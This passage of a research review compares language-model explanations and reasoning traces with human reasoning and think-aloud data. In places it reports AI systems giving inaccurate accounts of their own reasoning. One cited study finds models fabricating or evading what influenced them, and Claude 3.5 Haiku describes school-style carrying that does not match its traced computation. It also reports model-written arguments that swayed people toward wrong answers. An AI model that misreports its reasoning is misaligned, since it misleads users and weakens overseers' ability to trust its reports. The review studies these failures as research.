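Listing key words first brought the edits closer to human evidence but had little effect on how often they worked. On average, this method was less faithful than the second request but not the first, although the study describes it simply as less faithful. Compared with the first request, it did worse for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks and better for several smaller models. It is safer to conclude that closer agreement with people brought no consistent gain in faithfulness.

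Model size had a much larger effect. On e-SNLI, the share of successful rewrites rose from 20% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and the share of edits inside human highlights rose from 26% to 51%. Faithfulness and agreement with people can therefore improve together across models, even though changing the prompt can improve one without the other.

A successful rewrite shows that a particular change is enough to alter the model's answer, but other changes might do so too. Many rewrites leave the answer unchanged, so Randl and colleagues generate several candidates and keep one that the model classifies differently. In their experiments, this was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard attribution method that estimates each word's contribution by running the model many times with different words hidden.

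## How people judge model explanations

Automatic similarity scores often agree poorly with people's opinions of explanations, so researchers also ask people directly. They can ask whether an explanation is good, whether the reader would have given it, or whether it helps the reader decide if the answer is right. An explanation can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, a reader might like the argument that someone who hates winter because of its dead plants probably loves summer, even if the reader would never have thought of it. An explanation with an obvious mistake is bad, but it may stop a reader from accepting a wrong answer.

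In most studies, raters judge only whether the explanation is good. Researchers seem not to have asked raters directly whether they would have given a model's explanation themselves, although that question is the most relevant to whether models reason like people. In the imitation experiments, two people judged whether a particular annotator might have written an explanation, which is a similar question but concerns someone else's reasoning.

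### Model-written and crowd-written explanations

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations by GPT-3, a model from 2020, with explanations that crowd workers had written for existing datasets. It used 250 items from e-SNLI and 250 from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset with two sets of human explanations, CoS-E and ECQA. For each item, GPT-3 received the correct answer and 8 to 24 worked examples, and wrote one explanation. Three raters then chose the better of the GPT-3 and human explanations or called a tie.

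The worked examples contained explanations either from the crowd or from the researchers themselves. The table shows the percentage of judgements for each outcome.

| Human explanations | Examples in GPT-3's prompt | Human preferred | Tie | GPT-3 preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowd's | 20.3 | 34.9 | 44.8 |
| CoS-E | Researchers' | 7.2 | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| ECQA | Crowd's | 52.7 | 12.9 | 34.4 |
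| ECQA | Researchers' | 44.5 | 9.7 | 45.7 |
| e-SNLI | Crowd's | 63.6 | 11.6 | 24.8 |
| e-SNLI | Researchers' | 49.6 | 9.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so these percentages are mostly of historical interest. They also depend heavily on the quality of the human explanations. To explain why a cat can meow, one CoS-E worker wrote only that "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal". Raters can prefer a model's explanation to one like that even if the model doesn't reason the way people do.

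Raters had to treat the given answer as correct even if they disagreed with it. In pilot tests, the researchers had found it hard not to mark down explanations for answers they thought were wrong. This rule makes it easier to judge the explanation separately from the answer, but the ratings can't show whether an explanation would have helped anyone notice a mistake. The raters also didn't see the other answer options in CommonsenseQA, which probably put ECQA at a disadvantage, because its explanations also say why those options are wrong.

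In a second study, raters scored explanations one at a time. They had few complaints about GPT-3's grammar or factual accuracy, but said that its explanations often added nothing new or didn't support the answer. Only 31.5% of its NLI explanations and 46.3% of its commonsense ones were acceptable to all three raters. Overall acceptability correlated weakly with grammar (0.31), support for the answer (0.22) and new information (0.05), so none of these qualities alone explains what raters accepted.

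Wiegreffe and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick, from five GPT-3 explanations of the same item, one that all three raters would accept. On NLI, random choice succeeded for 14.7% of items, compared with 38.7% for the classifier when it had the sentence pair, the label and the explanation, and 30.9% when it had only the explanation. The classifier therefore achieved about two thirds of its improvement over random choice from the explanation alone. Some of that may reflect real merit, since a false or vague statement is often recognisable on its own, but judging whether a reason supports a label requires knowing the sentences and the label.

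Raters judged explanations on more than grammar. When the classifier replaced GPT-3's most probable explanation with another, they found the replacement less grammatical but more informative and more acceptable overall.

GPT-3 could explain the correct answer about equally well whether its prediction was right or wrong, so a high rating for an explanation is not evidence of how the model reached its answer.

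### What raters respond to

Later work on preferences gives some reason to think substance matters. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) used existing data on people's choices between two models' responses, mostly to mathematical and logical questions. They scored the responses on twelve qualities and trained a program to predict the choices from the scores. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors.

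But people in those datasets compared whole responses, so they may have chosen one because its final answer was right rather than because its explanation was better. The twelve qualities also didn't include length. More complete explanations are usually longer, so the analysis can't fully separate a preference for completeness from a preference for length.

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 216 people each rate eight explanations of movie recommendations from 1 to 5 on six statements about qualities such as transparency and persuasiveness. Fourteen models rated the same explanations. Longer explanations got higher ratings from both people (rank correlation 0.46) and models (0.51). Text that was harder to read also got higher ratings.

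The factual baseline in this study described the path through a database that had led the recommender to the movie. Other explanations came from a model that was given no information about the viewer or the recommender and made up viewing habits. People rated the factual explanations 3.12 on average and the invented ones 3.63. They were judging recommendations meant for someone else, which would have made the inventions harder to spot.

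The factual explanations were also much shorter, at about 28 words, and made up a fifth of the explanations people rated. Some of the correlation with length could therefore come from raters disliking factual explanations. Researchers would have to compare short and long versions of the same reason to find out whether length itself matters.

Reading an explanation can also change the reader's opinion of the answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against answers to 100 commonsense questions. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued that a bedroom was plausible because it is private, and implausible because many people share one.

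Different people then rated the plausibility of each answer from 1 to 5. On one dataset, wrong answers averaged 2.81 with an argument in favour and 1.85 with an argument against. On the other, the averages were 2.86 and 1.96. The arguments contained no new evidence about the situation, but they moved ratings by almost a point. A rater who says an explanation supports its label may therefore have been persuaded by the explanation, and might have reasoned differently without it.

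The arguments didn't always have the intended effect. People who read arguments for correct answers rated those answers 0.26 and 0.44 lower than an earlier group had without any argument. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious made people doubt it.

### Expert assessment of court decisions

Expert raters may judge explanations more strictly, and legal experts also have professional standards for what counts as a reason. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They used two automatic methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC searches for a short set of passages that is enough to produce the prediction and whose removal weakens it. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case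 and keeps the passages with the largest effect on the prediction.

A legal expert selected passages from the same ten cases, knowing that the court had found a violation but not how it had explained its decision. A second expert then assessed all 30 sets of passages, ten from each source, without seeing the rest of the case. For each set, this expert decided whether the passages supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to establish one. The expert answered no to both questions for nine of the ten ISR sets and seven of the ten MaRC sets.

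The first expert's choices are the closest evidence of what reasons a person would have given. This expert mostly chose whole paragraphs or long uninterrupted passages that told the story of the case in order. The automatic methods often returned fragments such as "stated that, based" or cut off a passage just before an important legal term.

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts, but this is hard to establish from sentence fragments. If a method marks half a sentence, the expert may reject it as incomprehensible even if the full sentence contains a fact that a lawyer would also rely on. Extending every fragment to the full sentence before the assessment would help to show whether the expert rejects the evidence itself or only how it is presented.

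MaRC also had the best scores on the study's main deletion tests, although it was designed to optimise very similar measures. The passages it selected had a large effect on the model's prediction, but the expert usually found them inadequate. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still get low ratings from experts.

### Language models as judges

Because experts are expensive, Namazov and colleagues tested whether models could replace the second expert. The table shows the models' agreement with the expert, measured by Cohen's kappa, with and without examples of the expert's assessments in the prompt.

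| Judge | Sufficient, no examples | Sufficient, examples | Supportive, no examples | Supportive, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

Agreement was weak, and the estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only 30 documents. Llama's best result was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), the only one of the twelve results whose interval lies entirely above zero. No other expert assessed the same documents, so we don't know how well two lawyers would have agreed. All three judge models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones might do better.

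Model judges have done better on narrower tasks. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, a 2026 study of whether models admit what influenced them, a model judge used defined categories to classify explanations as disclosure, fabrication or evasion. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of 500 explanations. That figure isn't corrected for chance, so it isn't directly comparable with the kappas above, but deciding whether an explanation mentions something is probably easier than deciding whether it is sufficient.

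In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), two people and a model judged whether explanations reconciled apparently contradictory statements. When the two people agreed, the model matched their verdict in 65 of 79 cases (82%). That figure excludes the cases where the people disagreed, which were probably the hardest. Agreement among all three judges was only 0.39 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

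In the movie study, people's ratings of the same explanation varied much more than the models' ratings. For one group of factual explanations, the standard deviation was 1.26 points among people and 0.55 among models. Wardatzky and colleagues also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 for people in the different groups. It was low for the models too, averaging 0.21 for the large open models and 0.03 for the small ones.

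Raters who give nearly every explanation a 3 or a 4 can have both a small spread and a low alpha, because alpha compares disagreement about individual explanations with the variation across all of them. A panel of models may therefore seem to agree more than people do while being little better at distinguishing between explanations. The panel's ratings would also understate how much readers differ, which matters when testing whether an explanation suits most people or only some.

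### Spotting wrong answers

In practice, people who use a model's answers need explanations that make mistakes easier to notice. They may also read them as accounts of how the model reached its answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), many participants, especially those who knew little about language models, thought that ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful. Three participants who knew a lot about such models strongly disagreed.

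Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

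Each of the five groups had 25 participants. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
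| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | – |
| Argument for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 83.0 |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 64.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments but not for traces. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw no explanation, and about the same number of wrong ones. They also judged answers correctly as often as people who saw both sides.

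The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, false trust was 47.3% with no explanation and between 40.9% and 43.9% with the various explanations. This contradicts the paper's statement that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust.

The differences may also be due to chance. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Acceptance of wrong answers was 7.3 points lower with two-sided arguments and 3.8 points higher with one-sided arguments. The results section reports no significance tests for these comparisons. Showing both sides is promising, but this experiment is too small to establish that it works.

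The last column reports whether participants said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes most often to the one-sided arguments, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written after R1 had answered, and least often to R1's own trace. Whether or not R1's traces are faithful, V3's arguments couldn't have been a record of R1's reasoning. People's sense that they understand how a model reached its answer is therefore poor evidence that they understand it.

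### Training explanations on human decisions

If people prefer explanations that don't help them, one remedy is to train a model on the decisions people make after reading its explanations. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a task in which people read a short social media post and decide whether a person or an AI wrote it. The explanations listed features to look for, such as informal language or neatly balanced phrases, but didn't give a verdict.

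The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who saw explanations from ordinary models. Only 51.3% of the decisions were correct. They then trained a simulator to predict what a person would decide after reading a given post and explanation. Finally, they trained the model Qwen 3.6 to write explanations that the simulator expected to lead people to the right decision. The main part of the reward was

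r = log S(y | x, e)

where x is the post, e is the explanation, y is the true author type (person or AI), and S is the simulator's probability that a reader would choose y. If the simulator gives the correct choice a probability of 0.8, the reward is −0.22, and if it gives 0.4, the reward is −0.92. The training also included a small penalty for length.

In the final experiment, 1,277 new participants made 14,789 decisions. Without explanations, their accuracy was 50.2%, no better than guessing. With explanations from a model trained on human decisions, it was 63.8% (95% confidence interval 62.2% to 65.3%). With the other kinds of explanation, it was between 51.2% and 55.2%. One of these kinds came from a model trained on 18,891 human preferences between pairs of explanations, so training on preferences did little to help people decide correctly.

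On a second task, identifying the party of a speaker in the US Congress, accuracy rose from 50.7% without explanations to 61.7% with the trained ones.

The trained explanations may work partly by hinting at the answer, so readers may have followed the hint rather than learned to recognise AI writing. The paper shows how the words "pumped" and "nervous" in one AI-written post could be described as informal emotional language, which suggests a human author, or as a neat emotional contrast, which suggests an AI. After training, 81.4% of the explanations for AI-written posts pointed to features associated with AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method.

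The experiment didn't include a group that saw only the model's verdict, though one would have helped to settle this. Another test would be to remove the explanations after some practice and see whether people still did better on new posts. Either way, Shu and colleagues rewarded explanations for leading to correct decisions, not for resembling human reasons or describing the model's own processing, and an explanation can lead to correct decisions without doing either.

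### When ratings are evidence of human-like reasoning

To use ratings to test whether a model gives human-like reasons, researchers could ask raters to write down their own reason before they see the model's, then say whether the two are the same. Raters who read the model's explanation first may adopt its reason, as the experiment with arguments for wrong answers suggests. Each item would need several raters, since people often have different reasons for the same label.

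Researchers would also need to control for style, for example by comparing the model's explanation with one of the same length and fluency that gives a weaker reason for the same label. If raters consistently prefer the model's explanation, they are probably responding to the reason. If they have no preference, the original ratings mostly reflected presentation. Without such a comparison, a high rating shows that raters liked an explanation, but not that they would have reasoned that way.

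## Comparing reasoning traces with people thinking aloud

People who wrote explanations for datasets such as e-SNLI and VariErr had already seen or chosen a label. Their explanations may leave out false starts, doubts and the order in which ideas came up. Psychologists study these with the think-aloud method, in which people say whatever comes to mind while they work on a task. A model's reasoning trace is the closest equivalent, because the model writes it before answering.

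### Talking during a task and explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, start from the idea that people can report only what they are attending to or still remember. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might hold the carried 3 and the intermediate product 315 in short-term memory, and could say them aloud. Someone adding 3 and 4 has no intermediate steps to report, because most people remember the sum. With long practice, other steps become automatic too, and people stop mentioning them.

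In this account, the effect of talking on the task depends on what people have to report:

- **Thoughts already in words.** The person only has to say them, so the task should go on as before.
- **Thoughts in another form, such as images.** The person has to translate them, which may slow the task without changing how they do it.
- **Reasons, or only certain kinds of thought.** The person has to do extra thinking, which may change how they do the task.

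In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, people who thought aloud solved as many problems as people who worked silently but took about 50% longer. In another, people had to give a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They needed fewer moves than people who gave no reasons, and did better on a harder version afterwards. Having to give reasons evidently made them plan more. NLI annotators also had to give reasons, so they may have thought of some reasons only because someone asked.

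### How accurate people are about their own reasoning

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often don't know what influenced them. In one study, 52 passersby in a store picked the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

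They also describe a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The experimenter casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported that the swinging cord had helped them. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

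Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what. To test this, a further study had women read a job application in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during the interview. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their judgments. Other people, who never saw the application, predicted these effects from short descriptions of the details. Across the four qualities, their predictions correlated with the women's reports at 0.77 to 0.99. For one of the qualities, intelligence, the women's reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.94, and the outsiders' predictions did so at 0.98. Even an accurate report is therefore weak evidence that someone has observed their own reasoning.

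A model trained on human text could learn the same general theories, so its explanation could match a person's without either being accurate.

Ericsson and Simon reply that in many of these studies, researchers asked for things people couldn't have remembered. Some researchers asked participants why they had acted differently from people in another experimental group, a comparison the participants never made during the task. Others asked too late, or included enough background in the question for participants to guess a plausible answer. Reports that people make during a task are much more accurate. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

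The two positions are closer than they seem. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their studies don't rule out accurate reports from people interrupted in the middle of a process. Ericsson and Simon accept that reports leave things out. If shoppers never noticed the position of the stockings, thinking aloud wouldn't have revealed its influence either. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who considered a think-aloud record "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". Such a record is good evidence that someone considered the ideas it mentions, but the person may also have taken steps that it leaves out.

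### How much people differ on one kind of puzzle

In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 2, 3, 5 and 5, a player might notice that 3 × 8 is 24 and then look for a way to make 8 (5 + 5 − 2). After the researchers excluded unusable recordings, 4,947 remained from 541 people. Software transcribed them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each transcript into a graph of the combinations the player had tried. Agreement between the model and two human coders was somewhat lower than agreement between the two coders.

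Another 60 people played without being asked to think aloud. They solved 53% of their problems, compared with 49% for people who thought aloud on the same problems, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking aloud added about seven seconds to an average of roughly two minutes. The same problems were hard for both groups, so talking probably didn't change how people approached them.

People approached the puzzles in different ways. Players worked backwards from 24, as in the example, in only 9% of recordings, and 58% of players never did it. Some problems could be solved only with division, and 47% of the people who failed them never tried dividing. Players also had a lot in common, since they repeated the same sequences of two or three operations far more often than a program that chose operations at random.

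A model that works backwards from 24 would therefore resemble some players and not others, which a comparison with the average player would hide.

### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, made a much broader comparison between models and people. They drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning from research in cognitive science, in four groups:

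- **Invariants** (4 elements) are properties that good reasoning keeps throughout, such as logical coherence.
- **Meta-cognitive controls** (5) are ways of monitoring and directing one's own reasoning. They include self-awareness, which means assessing one's own knowledge and abilities, and evaluation, which means judging whether the whole approach is working.
- **Representations** (7) are ways of organising information, for example by cause or by time.
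- **Operations** (12) are particular steps. Forward chaining goes from known facts towards the goal, selective attention picks out the relevant details, and verification checks a single step or conclusion.

The latest version of the paper covers 192,212 traces and lists 18 models as their sources. One of the 18 is actually a collection of 18,000 traces for image problems. Some of these traces come from existing datasets, and researchers built the others from templates and refined them with GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

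The comparison with people uses a much smaller set of 30 problems. Ten are story problems with a clear method, ten require a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are open-ended cases. Paid volunteers thought aloud while solving them, producing 1,346 human traces, or about 45 per problem. Fifteen text models each solved every problem once, producing 450 traces.

In one problem, which begins "You feel disconnected from a close friend", the friend is slow to answer texts but attentive in person. A volunteer and the model Olmo-3-7B both concluded that the friends had different communication styles. The volunteer used 285 words and talked about needing replies to feel reassured. The model used 744 words and wrote about "the situation the user described", as an outside observer would.

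### Labelling the traces

GPT-4.1 labelled all the traces. For each element, it marked the passages that showed the element and scored the trace 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). Li and colleagues wrote the labelling instructions with feedback from people on a pilot set of human traces. Their paper reports moderate agreement (0.593) between GPT-4.1 and two people, but on a separate task, deciding which elements research papers address.

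Similar projects give some idea of how reliable such labels can be. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the steps of model traces into 17 types. Its automatic labels agreed with experts' at a kappa of 0.811 over all steps, but only 0.594 when every type counted equally, because agreement was lower on rare types. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) uses just six types, from a scheme that teachers use to classify thinking. Its labelling model agreed with each of two people at about 0.91. Models can evidently label common, clearly defined steps well, but it is less certain that they can do so for the rarer of Li and colleagues' 28 elements, such as context awareness.

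Neither of these projects included human traces. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found that models usually go from remembering and understanding to applying and then evaluating, which is the order the scheme lists them in. This shows that categories from education can describe a model's trace, but it doesn't show that students would follow the same order on the same problems.

A label also doesn't show how well the reasoner carried out a step. Chen and colleagues found that when models double-checked their answers, the checks were mostly superficial and rarely led to real revisions.

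### More of almost everything, but less about oneself

Li and colleagues found that 25 of the 28 elements scored higher in the models' traces than in people's. They describe the elements as more densely packed in the models' traces, but they adjust only mildly for length, dividing by the logarithm of a trace's length. The model's trace about the slow-texting friend is 2.6 times as long as the volunteer's, yet this adjustment would lower the model's score by only about 12% relative to the volunteer's. The result therefore shows that models' traces contain more of the elements overall, but it doesn't show that they contain more per sentence.

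Two of the three exceptions are meta-cognitive controls. Context awareness scored about 22% higher in people's traces than in models', and self-awareness scored about 8% higher. The third exception, spatial organisation, was rare in both groups.

Models and people also responded differently to open-ended problems. Both used fewer elements than on story problems, but people showed slightly more self-awareness and goal management, while models showed less of each. Models also checked their work much less, whereas people checked about as much as on story problems. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check during training on problems with verifiable answers, and so check less when there is nothing to recalculate.

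### Signs of failure

Li and colleagues also compared correct with incorrect traces. GPT-4.1 judged each answer against a reference, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer when a problem had no checkable solution. On open-ended problems, GPT-4.1 could therefore mark someone's sensible but unusual answer as wrong.

The table gives average scores for five elements, adjusted for length.

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
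|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Forward chaining | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Li and colleagues conclude that people's traces reveal failure more clearly, which holds for coherence but not for checking. Coherence fell by 0.79 in people's incorrect traces and by only 0.18 in models', and a model can write a coherent argument for a wrong answer. In models' incorrect traces, verification fell by 0.58 and evaluation by 0.60, compared with 0.23 and 0.13 in people's, so a lack of checks is a stronger warning sign in a model's trace. Some of the drop in models' checking may come from the type of problem, if models made more of their mistakes on open-ended problems, where they check less anyway.

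The paper also reports that meta-cognitive controls made up 25% of people's reasoning in incorrect traces and 17% in correct ones. Some volunteers said they were bad at this kind of problem, but the self-awareness score hardly changed, from 0.82 in correct traces to 0.88 in incorrect ones. The published averages for the five controls add up to 3.72 in correct traces and 3.44 in incorrect ones, while the totals for all 28 elements are 21.3 and 15.8. The controls took a larger share in incorrect traces mainly because people used the other elements less.

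The averages also imply that about 38% of people's traces and 80% of models' traces were correct. With roughly 830 incorrect human traces but only about 90 incorrect model traces, differences between correct and incorrect traces would be harder to detect for models than for people.

### The order of the elements

To study order, Li and colleagues turned each trace into a graph. They linked each marked passage to the next and recorded when one passage contained another or covered nearly the same text. They then summarised many graphs as a typical sequence of up to seven elements, starting with the element that most often came first and repeatedly following the most common link to a new element.

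For the successful sequence, they followed the links most associated with correct answers. They measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which in its standard form is

NPMI = log[p(a, c) / (p(a) p(c))] / (−log p(a, c))

Here p(a) is the share of traces that contain link a, p(c) is the share that are correct, and p(a, c) is the share that are both. NPMI is 0 if the link and correctness are independent and positive if they occur together more often than chance. Suppose half of all traces are correct, 40% contain the link, and 30% are correct and contain it. NPMI is then log 1.5 / (−log 0.3), or 0.34.

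Models most often began with forward chaining, which came first in 45% of their traces on diagnosis problems. The successful sequence for those problems instead began with selective attention, so models did better when they first picked out what mattered. On the 30 shared problems, the successful sequences of people and models had five of their seven elements in common. Two random sets of seven from a list of 28 elements would share fewer than two on average, though some overlap is likely because elements such as logical coherence appear in most traces. The method builds each sequence one link at a time, so perhaps no single person or model followed all of it.

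### Prompting models with successful sequences

Li and colleagues next tested whether the successful sequences could improve models' answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the sequence for each problem type into written instructions, which they placed before the problem. The instructions for a dilemma were to identify the conflicting positions, then think of ways to resolve the conflict, then work out what would follow from each.

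The study covered 15 models and 11 types of problem, with 50 problems of each type. Each model had originally answered half of its problems correctly. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Ill-structured problems are cases, design tasks and dilemmas.

| Models | All types | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |
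| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |

The strongest five are open models from 2025 with 8 to 70 billion parameters, so newer models might respond differently. The weakest five lost accuracy overall but gained slightly on ill-structured problems, by an amount within the margin of error. Li and colleagues think that following a plan while solving a problem may be too demanding for weak models. Results varied widely between models, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in the middle group, lost 20.7 points on ill-structured problems.

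The experiment tests whether guidance makes answers more correct, but not whether it makes reasoning more like people's. *LITEX* did measure similarity to human explanations when it guided models with reasoning types. The human recordings in the experiment also cover only three of the 11 types of problem and include no dilemmas, so the guidance for dilemmas must have come from models' traces.

Even the gain in correctness is hard to interpret for dilemmas, which have no checkable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied both the instructions and the reference answers, so the instructions may have led other models to organise their answers as Claude does. One test would be to have Claude write instructions for the same elements in random order. If those helped just as much, the successful sequence would not be the cause of the gain.

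### Continuing a student's train of thought

A more direct test of resemblance is to have a model continue what a particular person was saying. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, February 2026) used 630 remarks by ten US students solving chemistry problems with a computer tutor. The study had GPT-4.1 act as a novice student and produce the next remark. In the simple condition, the model received only the student's previous remark. In the extended condition, it also received the problem, the student's earlier entries, the part of the screen the student was using and the tutor's feedback.

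The average cosine similarity between the model's remarks and the students' real ones was 0.16 in the simple condition and 0.19 in the extended one. These values are low, but the study doesn't compare them with the similarity between two students at the same step, which might also be low.

The researchers measured coherence by how similar a remark was to the context before it. The model's remarks scored higher than the students', by 0.22 in the simple condition and 0.44 in the extended one. The larger gap may come partly from repetition, because restating the problem makes a remark more similar to a context that includes it.

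For example, after a student said "Two atoms", the model set out the whole problem and solved it step by step. It did much the same after "Let's get the second hint". The prompt didn't describe how novices talk, so these results reflect the model's default behaviour. More detailed instructions, or training on real recordings, might make it sound more like the students.

Borchers and colleagues also asked the model to predict whether the student would get the next step right, either as a probability or as a yes or no. They repeated this with WizardLM-2-7B, a smaller open model. The students got about 36% of the steps right.

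| Prediction | Simple condition | Extended condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, average probability | 69% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, share of "yes" answers | 42% | 56% |
| WizardLM-2, average probability | 82% | 91% |
| WizardLM-2, share of "yes" answers | 88% | 74% |

Both models overestimated how often the students would succeed, though GPT-4.1 did so much less when it answered yes or no. More context usually increased the overestimate, but it reduced the overestimate in WizardLM-2's yes-or-no answers. GPT-4.1 was also poor at predicting which steps would go wrong. Its yes-or-no answers were right 54% of the time in the simple condition and 52.5% in the extended one, while always predicting failure would have been right about 64% of the time.

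With only ten students, one or two people's way of talking could have influenced all of these results.

### Speech and writing

The people in these studies spoke while the models wrote, which could by itself explain some of the differences. Ericsson and Simon mention a creativity test in which the number and kind of answers people gave differed between writing and speaking, apparently because people judged and censored their ideas more as they wrote. "Two atoms" is a normal thing to say to oneself, but a student asked to write down the same thought might have used a full sentence. Some of the models' extra coherence may therefore come from writing.

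People can also remember an intermediate result without saying it, whereas a model may need to write it down to use it later. Li and colleagues acknowledge that speakers leave out well-practised steps, which could explain why most elements scored lower in people's traces. They argue that this makes people's higher scores for self-awareness and context awareness more notable. But people may talk about themselves more readily than they write about themselves. The wording of the problems matters too. In the problem about the slow-texting friend, "you" prompts a volunteer to imagine being in that situation, while a model may take it to mean the user.

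Another difficulty is that people sometimes stop talking. In the Game of 24 study, nearly a fifth of the original recordings contained nothing relevant to the task, even though the software reminded quiet players to talk. Ericsson and Simon note that people tend to fall silent when a task becomes very demanding, so the recordings may miss the hardest moments. Researchers can't treat those gaps as evidence that people reason less than models do.

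Having some volunteers type their thoughts as they work would help separate the effects of speech from differences in reasoning, although typing might also change how people think. Li and colleagues' recordings, with about 45 people per problem, could also provide the human baseline that their comparison lacks.

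## Whether a human-like explanation describes what the model did

Asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024, answers 95. Asked how it got that answer, it describes the method people learn in school: 6 plus 9 is 15, so write 5 and carry the 1. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model's internal computation works differently.

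Anthropic's researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to particular concepts, and traced how some features activate others. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. Suppose the estimate is about 92. The last digits, 6 and 9, give a sum ending in 5, and the number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model doesn't need to carry the 1. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares some of these features to a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60.

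Other models may add in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and concluded that they represent numbers on a helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm, which also differs from the school method. On a clock with ten hours, for example, moving nine hours on from 6 brings the hand to 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

A comparison with human explanations would not have revealed the problem. Most people who learned addition at school would give the same steps, so the model's explanation would be very similar to a human reference. Readers would also rate it highly, because carrying is a correct method and gives 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating. If so, the explanation is human-like for a reason unrelated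 to how the model calculates.

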